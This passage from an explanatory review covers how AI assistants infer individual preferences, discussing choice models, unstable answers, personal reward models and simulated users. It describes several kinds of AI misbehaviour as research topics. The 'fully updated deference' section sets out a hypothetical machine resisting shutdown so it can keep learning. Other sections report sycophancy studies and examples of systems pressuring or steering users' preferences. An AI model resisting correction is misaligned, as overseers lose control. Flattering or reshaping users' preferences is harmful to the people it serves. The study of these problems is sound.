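Considered answers also vary, which is the greater difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their own values. They also describe research on a famous puzzle about gambling, in which people disagreed about the rational answer and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. When Handa and colleagues asked readers to rank what mattered to them in news articles, the rankings predicted their choices poorly. It is therefore better to treat a statement made on reflection as further evidence with its own likelihood.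 It deserves more weight if the woman repeats it on different days and acts on it.

### Regret and temptation in books

Russell's proposal has an advantage here, because writers often state what their characters wanted as well as what they did. A novelist may write that a man despised himself as he lit the cigarette. That sentence gives the action and the preference separately, as do the tasks with known rewards in Shah and colleagues' experiment. A system trained on many such scenes could learn that people commonly regret relapsing and seldom regret quitting, and that they underestimate how long papers take. This would help fill in the likelihoods in the smoker's table.

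The theorem also applies to learning from books. The novelist judged that lighting the cigarette was a lapse, and the system learns that judgment. A temperance pamphlet and a tobacco advertisement would label the same act differently. Research cited by Armstrong and Mindermann found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so what the system learns also depends on the language of the books.

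Even so, taking the assumption from text has some advantage over having a programmer choose it. If people can understand one another only because they share assumptions, their writing is a sensible place to look for those assumptions, and a thousand writers are less likely to all have the same blind spot than one programmer is to have it. But a system might confuse acts people regret with acts others condemn, a risk that also applies to the moral verdicts Alizadeh and colleagues obtained from language models. To check for this, a builder could have a model predict which of a person's recent choices they will regret, then compare the predictions with what the person says a month later.

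### When a small error becomes a large one

Every choice model is somewhat wrong, and some errors do much more damage than others. If the builder assumes the wrong β in the exponential rule, all the inferred utilities grow or shrink together and their order stays the same, but a wrong discount rate can change the order. Suppose the smoker is indifferent between a pleasure worth 2 now and a health benefit four days from now. Her discount rate k is 1, so the benefit is really worth 2 × (1 + 4), or 10.

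| Discount rate the builder assumes | Inferred value of the benefit | Choice between the benefit and a pleasure worth 4 at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.0 | Benefit (correct) |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | Benefit (correct) |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | Pleasure (wrong) |
| 0 | 2.0 | Pleasure (wrong) |

More observations would only measure the 2 more precisely. If the benefit were years away, the inferred value would be almost proportional to the assumed rate, so halving the rate would roughly halve the weight the machine gives to her long-term health.

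In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate work out how far behaviour can depart from the standard choice models before the inferred reward goes wrong. A wrong β does not spoil the inference under the exponential rule, but a wrong discount rate spoils it under all the standard models. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that very mild errors in the choice model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Neither paper establishes how often this happens. In Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, a slightly wrong but exact model did less harm than a flexible, approximate one. A builder can look for trouble by repeating the inference with several plausible choice models. If the preferred option changes, the data are not enough to determine what the person prefers.

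### Answers that change from day to day

So far the woman's preferences have stayed fixed while she acted on them imperfectly, but preferences also change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how steady people's moral choices are over a couple of weeks. Participants chose which of two invented patients should get the only kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life a transplant would add, past drinking and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 pairs, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

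On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. An earlier, smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), found rates of 10 to 18 per cent for controversial cases. The instability limited what a model could learn. When Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

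Among the more stable people, the models fitted to successive sessions relied on fewer features. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a machine should follow their later choices. Or they may have been tired and stopped reading the whole description, in which case their earlier choices were better. It is impossible to tell which from the choices alone. Keswani and colleagues consider this a basic limit of learning from choices and recommend asking people for their reasons.

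Noise also explains part of the pattern. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers from each session, and careless answers alone would make those models disagree. There is weaker evidence that preferences really changed. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and elapsed time. For the least stable group, a model's errors increased with time after training in three of four comparisons.

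Repeating questions both within a session and across sessions gives a builder a way to separate noise from change. Suppose someone gives different answers to the same question 18 per cent of the time within a session and 30 per cent of the time a month apart (invented figures). If a real change of mind would reverse the answer, and the noise stays the same, the probability c of a change satisfies:

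```
0.30 = (1 − c) × 0.18 + c × 0.82

c = 0.12 / 0.64 = 0.19
```

About one preference in five has changed. The calculation still cannot tell a considered change from a bad mood that lasted all session.

Which preference to follow depends on why it changed. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests using the earlier preference if someone has given in to temptation, and the later one if their circumstances have changed, such as through illness or parenthood. This is sensible in clear cases, but if the smoker started again because her new friends smoke, it is hard to say whether she gave in to temptation or her circumstances changed.

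A Bayesian learner can allow for changes in preference, whatever the cause, by widening its posterior a little each month. If the variance of a preference weight starts at 0.25 and grows by 0.05 a month, it reaches 0.85 after a year without new evidence, so new choices soon outweigh old ones. Giving recent choices more weight helps when a person's preferences have changed, but it discards useful data when the person is merely erratic.

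*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) notes that people's first few choices can be unstable and may not reflect the preferences they eventually settle on. This is a particular problem with new users, because a system with no data about a user learns most from those first choices. The system can repeat an early question later, which takes the user a few seconds and shows whether their answer has changed.

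### Preferences that the machine can change

Some changes in preference come from the machine itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann show why a machine that is trying to satisfy preferences might cause them. Suppose it can either leave a woman alone, which is worth 10 by her present preferences, or pressure her into wanting something very easy to supply, which is worth 9 by those same preferences. But the machine gives a 1 per cent probability to the theory that whatever she wants under pressure is what she truly wants in that situation, and on that theory the result is worth 200. The expected value of pressuring her is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200, or about 10.9, which is more than 10, so the machine does it. The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows theirs. If she is prone to mistakes, the machine has a further reason to take over, because it can pursue her preferences better than she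 does.

The paper detects such manipulation by checking whether the machine has put her in a situation where her behaviour serves her original reward badly. It acknowledges that this test has no natural zero point. A machine that fails to make her perfectly rational would also count as overriding her.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) lets a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to the machine, and compares eight definitions of acting in that person's interests. Every definition either allowed influence that people would object to or made the machine too cautious to be very useful. For example, a machine that serves the woman's final preferences gains by making them easy to satisfy, while one that serves only her initial preferences will keep acting on wishes she has outgrown.

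Russell's remarks to 80,000 Hours suggest that no one has preferences free of all influence. He points out that children who grow up in the wild do not write poetry or try to learn physics, and that this kind of curiosity is a product of thousands of years of culture. Asking her which influences she welcomes is therefore more workable than aiming for the preferences she would have had without any. She may want an app that weakens her craving and object to one that strengthens it. Her answer is again only evidence, and a machine that can change her preferences could also change her views about influence, so it must ask her before it influences her.

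### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. A preference shows which option someone favours but not the values behind the choice. Some values, such as friendship and a career, may also have no common scale, so a machine could not learn a fixed rate at which a person would trade one for the other. The paper proposes that a system should instead follow standards that suit its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on them.

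The kidney study gives their argument some support. People contradicted themselves most when many considerations conflicted, and Keswani and colleagues suggest that some participants had not yet formed preferences. If so, a more accurate choice model would not reveal anything more about those participants' preferences. But the same participants were fairly consistent on the easier pairs, so a model of their preferences can still be useful, even if its precision is limited. Russell's test also answers part of the objection about values, because people compare whole lives and can say that they have no preference.

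Role standards let someone help a person without first deciding whether her choice was a mistake. When a smoker asks for nicotine patches, a good pharmacist sells them to her and does not hide her cigarettes. The pharmacist does not need to know whether her last packet was a lapse. An assistant could follow a similar rule while the evidence is unclear, but it would still need some idea of what the person wants in order to respect her wishes and offer useful help. People also disagree about what the standards should be, so finding ones they would accept requires learning their preferences about the standards too.

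## Testing the model of one person

A builder can test a model of one person by withholding some of that person's choices, fitting the model to the rest and seeing how well it predicts the withheld ones. It makes sense to withhold the latest choices, because the finished system will have to predict later choices from earlier ones. The builder should drop any test choice that nearly repeats one used for fitting, since the model could get it right from memory.

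Accuracy is the share of test choices in which the person chose the option the model predicted. Log-loss also accounts for the probability the model gave that option. Neither figure means much until the builder compares it with the scores of the population prior alone and of a model fitted to somebody else, and with how often the person gives the same answer when asked again.

In this invented example, a canteen's assistant predicts 100 of a diner's choices between two dishes. Nearly everyone would make the same choice in 80 of them, such as fresh or stale bread, but people would differ on the other 20, such as mild or hot curry.

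| Predictor | Right on the 80 easy choices | Right on the 20 divisive ones | Accuracy | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population prior | 76 | 11 | 87% | 0.296 |
| Another diner's model | 76 | 9 | 85% | 0.422 |
| This diner's model | 76 | 13 | 89% | 0.334 |
| The diner's own answers, asked again | 78 | 18 | 96% | – |

The prior predicts 87 per cent of her choices correctly without any data about her, and the model refined with her data predicts 89 per cent. Her data added two correct predictions, both among the 20 divisive choices, and these could be luck. Someone guessing with the prior's 55 per cent success rate on those choices would get 13 or more right about one time in four.

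The model had a worse log-loss than the prior because it was too confident. It gave a probability of 90 per cent to each of its 20 predictions about divisive dishes, but only 65 per cent came true. If it had given each one 65 per cent, its log-loss would have been 0.288, slightly better than the prior's.

The diner's own consistency limits how accurately any model can predict her choices, though the limit is higher than the rate at which she repeats her answers on a retest. Someone who picks her usual option 90 per cent of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, but a model that always predicts her usual option is right 90 per cent of the time. Even a perfect model would have got some choices wrong in the kidney study, because people did not always give their usual answer. Retests can also mismeasure consistency, because people who remember their first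 answer seem more consistent than they are and people who have changed their minds seem less so.

Ratings can be much less consistent than choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes 44 cases in the PRISM chatbot ratings where someone rated the same answer to the same prompt twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched only for gaps of at least 15 points, so the cases do not show how common such inconsistency is.

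### Calibration and the people an average hides

A model is calibrated if the choices it gives an 80 per cent probability happen about 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, the builder sorts the predictions into bands, such as 75 to 85 per cent, and counts how many in each band came true. If the model is overconfident, the builder can move its probabilities towards 50 per cent, using a separate set of choices to decide how far.

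One user seldom makes enough choices to fill the bands, so builders pool predictions about many users, which can hide serious errors. Suppose a model makes one prediction about each of 1,000 users, each with 80 per cent confidence. The predictions come true for 84 per cent of the 900 users with common tastes and 44 per cent of the 100 with unusual tastes, or 80 per cent overall. The model looks perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong about more than half of the users with unusual tastes.

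*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) found that in real data, too, a few people can account for most of an average. Raj took a reward model trained on the pooled choices of PRISM participants and adjusted its scores for each of 1,394 people. One number stretched or compressed the scale to match how that person used it, and another moved it up or down. As in the two-level model, both numbers were a compromise between the person's own ratings and the population average.

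The typical error in predicting a rating fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this improvement. It stayed at 68.3 per cent on pairs of answers, because stretching a scale does not change which of two answers scores higher. Log-loss on pairs improved by 5.7 per cent on average, but the median change was close to zero and a minority of unusual users accounted for the gain, so a builder who saw only the average would have wrongly thought that most people benefited.

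Breaking the results down by demographic group would probably not have identified these users. Raj tested six characteristics, including age, education and politics. Only gender was clearly linked to the adjustments, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in one of them. The builder can instead find the users for whom the personal model does worst relative to the population prior, then test them again on new choices, because some will have looked badly served only by chance.

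### Language models that imitate particular people

The largest tests of individual models use language models that answer surveys as a particular person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. Each talked to an automated voice interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then took surveys and played games for money, and repeated both about two weeks later. The researchers put each person's transcript in a language model's prompt and had it answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. They had removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview.

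The first results came from GPT-4o. In a 2026 revision, the team repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5.

| Information about the person | Exact answers correct, GPT-4o | Exact answers correct, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

Participants repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. The team originally divided accuracy by this figure, which gave the GPT-4o interview agents a score of 0.83. But always choosing the sample's most common answer is right 59.3 per cent of the time and would score 0.75. The distance each agent covered from 59.3 towards 79.5 is a more informative measure. The GPT-4o interview agents covered 31 per cent of it, and the newer Claude agents with both sources covered 67 per cent. The Claude agents had therefore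 learned a good deal about individuals. GPT-4o with demographic facts did worse than always choosing the most common answer.

A conventional program built from decision trees, with no language model, reached 72.6 per cent. It predicted a person's answer from their other survey answers and demographic facts, after learning from about 840 other participants' answers to the same question. When it learned from 200 other participants, it reached 69.8 per cent, about the same as the Claude interview agents. A language model is therefore most useful for a question that few other people have answered. After collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

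*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. It used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions each about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. An earlier study had reported that imitations built from this dataset were 72 per cent accurate, which was 88 per cent of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, on topics from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm, and had GPT-4.1 imitate each of the 1,784 who took part.

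The accuracy score in this study includes partial credit for near misses. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the imitation answered 6, the imitation scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether the imitations put people in the right order on each question.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, answers from GPT-4.1 | 0.734 | 0.08 |
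| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the model 500 of a person's answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a model given no information about the person, and most of that gain came from the 14 demographic facts. The correlation rose more. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that uses only demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while a model that uses all their answers might predict 3 and 5. Both models are wrong by one point for each person, but only the second ranks the two people correctly. A correct ranking helps in choosing which person to offer something to, but is less useful for deciding what one person wants.

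The imitations were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Some gaps like these arise because some groups answer less consistently than others. In Park and colleagues' revised study, the accuracy of the agents with both sources differed by 5.2 points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups, and the gap in people's own retests was the same size. A builder who finds that a model predicts one group less accurately should compare that group's retest rate with other groups' before attributing the difference to the model.

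In *Synthetic Personalities* (June 2026), Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results using the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. They built imitations of 500 people from up to 766 of each person's answers and tested them on 183 other questions. They tried three open language models, five amounts of information, two ways of presenting it and two reasoning modes, which gave 60 versions and more than two million answers. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, again with credit for near misses on numerical and ordered answers, and the best correlation was 0.59.

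They measured how much of this accuracy came from information about the person in one version, built on the Qwen 3 model. The model scored 65 to 66 per cent with no information about the person, 70.6 per cent with demographic facts, and 76.2 per cent with all 766 answers, a gain of 10.8 points over no information. On the third of questions that were hardest to answer without knowing about the person, it scored 8.6 points higher with all the answers than with demographic facts alone. On the easiest third, the gain was only 2.2 points, because accuracy was already near 90 per cent.

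The raw answers usually worked better than a written summary of them. For example, one woman chose the lowest of six ratings for being annoyed by interruptions, and the summary said only that she "does not react annoyed", which left out how strong her answer was.

Kinzinger and Hartmann think that each question in the German panel gives more information about a person than one in Twin-2K-500 does. They may be right, but the test questions also differed. Kinzinger and Hartmann drew theirs at random from the same questionnaire that supplied the model's information, whereas Peng and colleagues wrote new studies. Only 3.8 per cent of the German test questions, about seven, concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about things like migration, housing, work and income, and a model that correctly infers someone's working hours has not learned a preference. The 10.8 points are good evidence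 that language models can use a long record of one person, but weak evidence that they can learn what that person wants.

### Real users and simulated ones

Tests of personalised reward models are closer to the task of predicting preferences, because people choose between two chatbot answers. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* introduced PersonalRewardBench, which uses the recorded choices of 131 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and 723 PRISM participants. The builders first kept only users with at least five choices. They then used a language model to select questions on which tastes might differ, and kept pairs of answers on which five automated judges disagreed.

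This removes most of the easy choices that inflated accuracy in the canteen example. But the pairs on which automated judges disagree aren't necessarily those on which people disagree, and accuracy on the remaining pairs doesn't measure how often a model would be right in ordinary use. The median Chatbot Arena user contributed only seven pairs. *P-GenRM* (2026), a reward model tested on part of this benchmark, needs three earlier choices from each user. That leaves four pairs for testing a typical Arena user, so the only possible accuracies are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. Researchers can use the benchmark to compare methods across many users, but not to establish that a model is good enough for one of them.

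Even a reliable score may not predict how well the finished system performs. Raj cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which the accuracy of personalised reward models only weakly predicted the accuracy of the systems that used them, with rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.31.

Because real users provide so few choices, many researchers simulate them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate 1,500 users with profiles taken from PRISM. The simulated users made about 110,000 choices, or roughly 73 each, while the median PRISM participant in PersonalRewardBench has 22. Simulated users are good for checking whether a method works as designed, especially if the researcher sets their preferences and can compare them with what the method recovers. They are much weaker evidence that the method would work for the real people whose profiles were used.

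A profile does not determine someone's choices. *Drift* (2025) notes that what PRISM participants wrote about themselves may not match the preferences behind their ratings. When a profile leaves a choice open, a language model tends to give its own typical answer. When Park and colleagues gave Claude only a person's demographic facts, its answers matched the person's only 61 per cent of the time, but matched the answers it gave with no information 75 per cent of the time. A population simulated this way lacks many of the differences a personal model has to learn.

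Simulated users can also be easier to learn from because researchers discard their ties and inconsistent choices. To remove a language model's bias towards whichever option comes first, Shen and colleagues showed each pair of outputs to their simulated characters in both orders, and used a choice as feedback only if it was the same both times and not a tie. But real users are sometimes indifferent or inconsistent, so a test that leaves out such choices will overstate how fast the system learns. The low-rank method described earlier did much better on simulated users than on real people, although the tasks also differed.

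### What accurate predictions leave open

In most of these tests, people's answers have no financial consequences. The games in Park and colleagues' study are an exception, because participants could keep or share real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave a mean error of 0.28. Agents given participants' interviews and survey answers had an error of 0.29, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Individual choices were therefore consistent enough to be predicted better than the average predicts them, but the two-hour interviews did not help the agents do so. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money is at stake. A builder whose system will spend a user's money should therefore test it on the user's purchases as well as on what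 the user says about them.

Good results in familiar situations may not carry over to new ones. The imitations in Peng and colleagues' study strongly favoured preselected options in a classic published experiment, as people do, but not in a newly designed one. The language model's training data probably included accounts of the classic experiment. A builder can estimate how a model will perform on a new kind of choice by withholding a whole subject, for example by fitting the model to choices about meals and travel and testing it on gifts. This gives a lower but more realistic score than withholding choices at random, though it still covers only subjects on which the person has made choices.

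Some preferences have never affected a choice. A healthy 30-year-old may never have had to weigh a longer life against a less painful one, so the builder has no past choice of hers to withhold for testing. The builder can ask her to imagine the choice, as in Russell's test with two films, but she may make up her answer on the spot. If she answers differently a month later, the builder can learn little about the model from its error on that question.

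Accurate predictions also do not show how much someone cares, because people whose preferences differ widely in strength can make nearly the same choices, as in Sun and colleagues' analysis. A test on purchases cannot show whether the smoker wanted her cigarettes or bought them in a lapse.

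## Acting on an uncertain model of one person

An assistant has to act on its model of a person before the model is complete. It can follow its best guess, ask her, or choose something she will accept whether or not the guess is right. The best option depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much she would lose if it were wrong.

### A present for the vegan

Suppose the assistant is choosing a birthday present for the vegan who voted for Trump. Given her vote, it assigns a probability of 0.52 to her avoiding animal products only for her health. If that is her only reason, a wool jumper is worth +10 to her; otherwise it is worth −30, because it would upset her. A cotton jumper is worth 4 either way. The assistant can also ask her about wool and then buy whichever jumper suits her answer, but asking subtracts 1 from the present's value because it spoils the surprise. All these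 values are invented.

```
give wool:    0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × (−30)  =  −9.2
give cotton:                                4.0
ask first:    0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 4 − 1  =   6.1
```

Health is the most likely reason for her diet, but acting on that guess is the worst option because she would lose three times as much from a wrong guess as she would gain from a right one. The best option changes as the assistant becomes more confident.

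| Probability that wool is welcome | Wool | Cotton | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −26.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | Cotton |
| 0.52 | −9.2 | 4.0 | 6.1 | Ask |
| 0.73 | −0.8 | 4.0 | 7.4 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 8.4 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 8.9 | Wool |

Asking her is best when the probability that she would say yes is between about 17 and 97 per cent. Below that range she would probably say no, and above it she would almost certainly say yes, so the question isn't worth asking. If the assistant can't reach her, it should buy wool only if the probability is above 85 per cent.

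These thresholds assume that the model is calibrated and that she answers truthfully. If the model assigns a probability of 99 per cent to guesses that are right 90 per cent of the time, the assistant will buy wool without asking and get an average value of 6, when asking would have got 8.4. If she politely says wool is fine when she dislikes it, asking loses much of its value. At a probability of 0.52, buying cotton becomes better than asking once she would hide her dislike more than about 13 per cent of the time.

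A person can sometimes show a robot their preferences without being asked. In slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell describes someone who values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. The robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. It watches the person take two paperclips, two staples or one of each, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Two staples are worth the most at first, at $1.02, but the robot would then make 90 staples, for a total of $46.92. By taking one of each, the person gives up two cents but shows the robot that they value the two items almost equally, so it makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

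### Fully updated deference

An assistant that is 99 per cent sure about the jumper stops asking, which is sensible, but the same calculation is more worrying when it determines whether a machine will let people stop it.

Robbie's hotel booking illustrates a general result. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell prove that a robot never does worse by proposing an action than by taking it at once, provided the human stops exactly the actions that would make her worse off. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth changes the numbers so that Robbie is 90 per cent sure Harriet will like the hotel, with its value to her spread evenly from −10 to +90. Booking at once is then worth 40, and consulting her first is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5.

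The advantage of consulting Harriet has fallen from 8 to 0.5, and a small error rate can remove it. Neth points out that Robbie may misunderstand her answer, for example because of a noisy line. With these numbers, Robbie would do better to book without asking if it mistook yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

Neth also doubts that a machine will always accept more information. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating can take too much computation to be practical, so an advanced machine should expect to make mistakes sometimes, and refusing even free information can then be rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers every combination of robot beliefs and human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice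 depends on only five statistics. A machine therefore defers only if it has particular beliefs about the human.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more general objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a deliberately absurd example:

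1. A machine thinks it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips.
2. Its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against blue paperclips.
3. If the machine guesses between the other two theories, it expects to achieve half of what is possible. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want. It should therefore comply if it expects people to achieve more than half by themselves.
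4. The machine has a better option. It can prevent the shutdown, find out which of the two theories is right and then act on it. By its own estimate, this achieves nearly everything.
5. The machine can foresee all this, so the prospect of learning later gives it a reason to resist being switched off now.

The people in the example want none of the three things. The machine's uncertainty doesn't protect them, because every theory it considers is wrong.

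Russell replied that a machine could reach such a conclusion only if its prior gave zero probability to everything else people might want. Builders therefore need to ensure that the model can represent people's true preferences, and the machine will then be cautious and ask permission as it learns. Russell thinks that if the prior narrowly misses the truth and the machine achieves 99.9 per cent of what would have been possible, people would still probably do far better than by their own efforts. He also pointed out that continuing to observe is an action people might object to, for example if the machine is blocking a railway line. Unless the machine is certain they would allow it, it should tell them what it is doing and let them stop it.

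Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on an average over the remaining possibilities. He expects that, for any learning rule anyone now knows how to state, this average would be so far from what people want that pursuing it would destroy everything they value. A machine with a flawed rule would still resist correction, although nobody would need to correct one with a perfect rule.

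Astral Codex Ten concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. A simple model can become confident of the wrong answer, as with the vegan whose husband does the cooking. Russell's 99.9 per cent also assumes that the loss is small, whereas Skalse and Abate found that mild errors in a choice model can produce large errors in the inferred reward. None of this shows that the result would be as disastrous as Yudkowsky expects. The dispute remains open, and four years after the exchange, *The Veto Variable* (2026) still makes deference depend on calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational human. It also cites a result by Carey that a machine with a wrong prior can resist correction even within Russell's framework.

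The builder of a shopping assistant doesn't have to wait for an answer. They can set a fixed rule that the assistant must get confirmation for any purchase that would be costly to reverse, regardless of the assistant's confidence level.

### Agreeing with a familiar user

A more immediate problem is that assistants already in use can defer too much to a user. Agreement is appropriate if the user is right or has stated a genuine preference. Sycophancy is agreement that the facts or the situation don't justify, and knowing a user's history can make an assistant more sycophantic.

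Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 38 students at American colleges a chatbot for two weeks, and the students averaged 90 queries each. Five language models then advised on personal conflicts from Reddit in which readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The researchers counted advice as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

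| Model | Sycophantic advice with no history | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

How well a model understood the user's personality made no significant difference. Jain and colleagues suggest that instructions to personalise may matter more than what the profile contains. But the model's explanations of political issues moved closer to the user's views only if it had inferred those views correctly.

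In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only unjustified agreement. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users, each containing a claim that the model might wrongly endorse. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised unjustified agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, including by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile had little effect, so the content of the profile did matter in this test.

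The two studies also found different effects from context that contains nothing personal. In the first, unrelated conversations made three models more agreeable, while in the second, a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding made models slightly less agreeable. The studies used different tasks, and neither measured how often ordinary users get unjustified agreement.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97 per cent for sycophancy caused by stored memories and 53 per cent for bringing memories into unrelated subjects. But the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that provoked these failures, so the rates are a poor guide to normal use. The test also includes 100 questions that do require a stored memory, so a model can't pass by ignoring everything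 it knows about the user. GPT-5.2 misused memories least, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using them when they were needed. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for another error, in which a model confirms that it remembers something the user never told it.

In the two-level model, a user's history is evidence about her preference weights, not about the facts that describe each option. Her veganism should change which recipes the assistant suggests, but not its answer to whether a vegan diet provides enough vitamin B12. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that systems withhold profiles, or summarise them differently, when a task calls for correction. To do this, a system must recognise such tasks, and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether systems can judge when a memory should affect an answer. A builder can check whether a profile changes factual answers by asking the same questions with and without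 it.

A reward model can learn the same fault from its training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in three datasets of human preferences that people favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, though this varied with who was judging. When the user made an invalid moral claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while raters in a five-country project slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

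### Making people easier to predict

A system can also improve its predictions by changing the person. Russell argues that a social media algorithm that maximises clicks can get more of them by making its users more extreme, because someone with strong political views clicks more predictably than someone with mixed ones. The introduction to his interview with 80,000 Hours presents this as something algorithms have already learned to do, but Russell calls the claim hypothetical.

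Suppose a feed gets 5 clicks a day from a user with mixed tastes. If it pushed her towards one political position, it would get 3 clicks a day for the first 20 days and 8 a day after that. Over 100 days, steering her would get 700 clicks, while leaving her alone would get 500. Steering produces more clicks in total only over periods longer than about 33 days. An algorithm that maximises the chance of the next click would therefore not plan such a change, although it may still cause one.

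*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which language models learn from people's preferences while their output changes those preferences. It notes that existing evidence comes from artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two classes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personal models but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become the user's wishes, so that pursuing them can be presented as giving her what she wants.

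*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing opinions. A learner whose choice model leaves out this resistance would wrongly infer that they dislike the items.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on influence. It compares how a person's preferences would develop with the system and under some baseline, such as a simpler system:

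```
D_t = distance between her expected preferences at time t
      with the system and under the baseline

sum of D_t over the whole period  ≤  B
shift in any single step          ≤  δ_max
```

B limits the total influence and δ_max limits how fast it can happen. If a builder can't observe preferences directly, the paper suggests comparing what people choose in a fixed situation. Nobody can observe the same woman both with and without the system, so the builder would have to compare groups of similar users. The limit also treats all change alike, so it would restrict a system that taught her to enjoy opera as much as one that shortened her attention span, unless the builder chose a baseline that allowed for the opera.

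### What a profile reveals

The links between tastes that help an assistant choose presents also let it infer things the user never told it. In the earlier example of the three reasons for being vegan, the model gave a vegan an 11.5 per cent chance of having voted for Trump. If it learned only that she had bought leather, its estimate would rise to 21 per cent.

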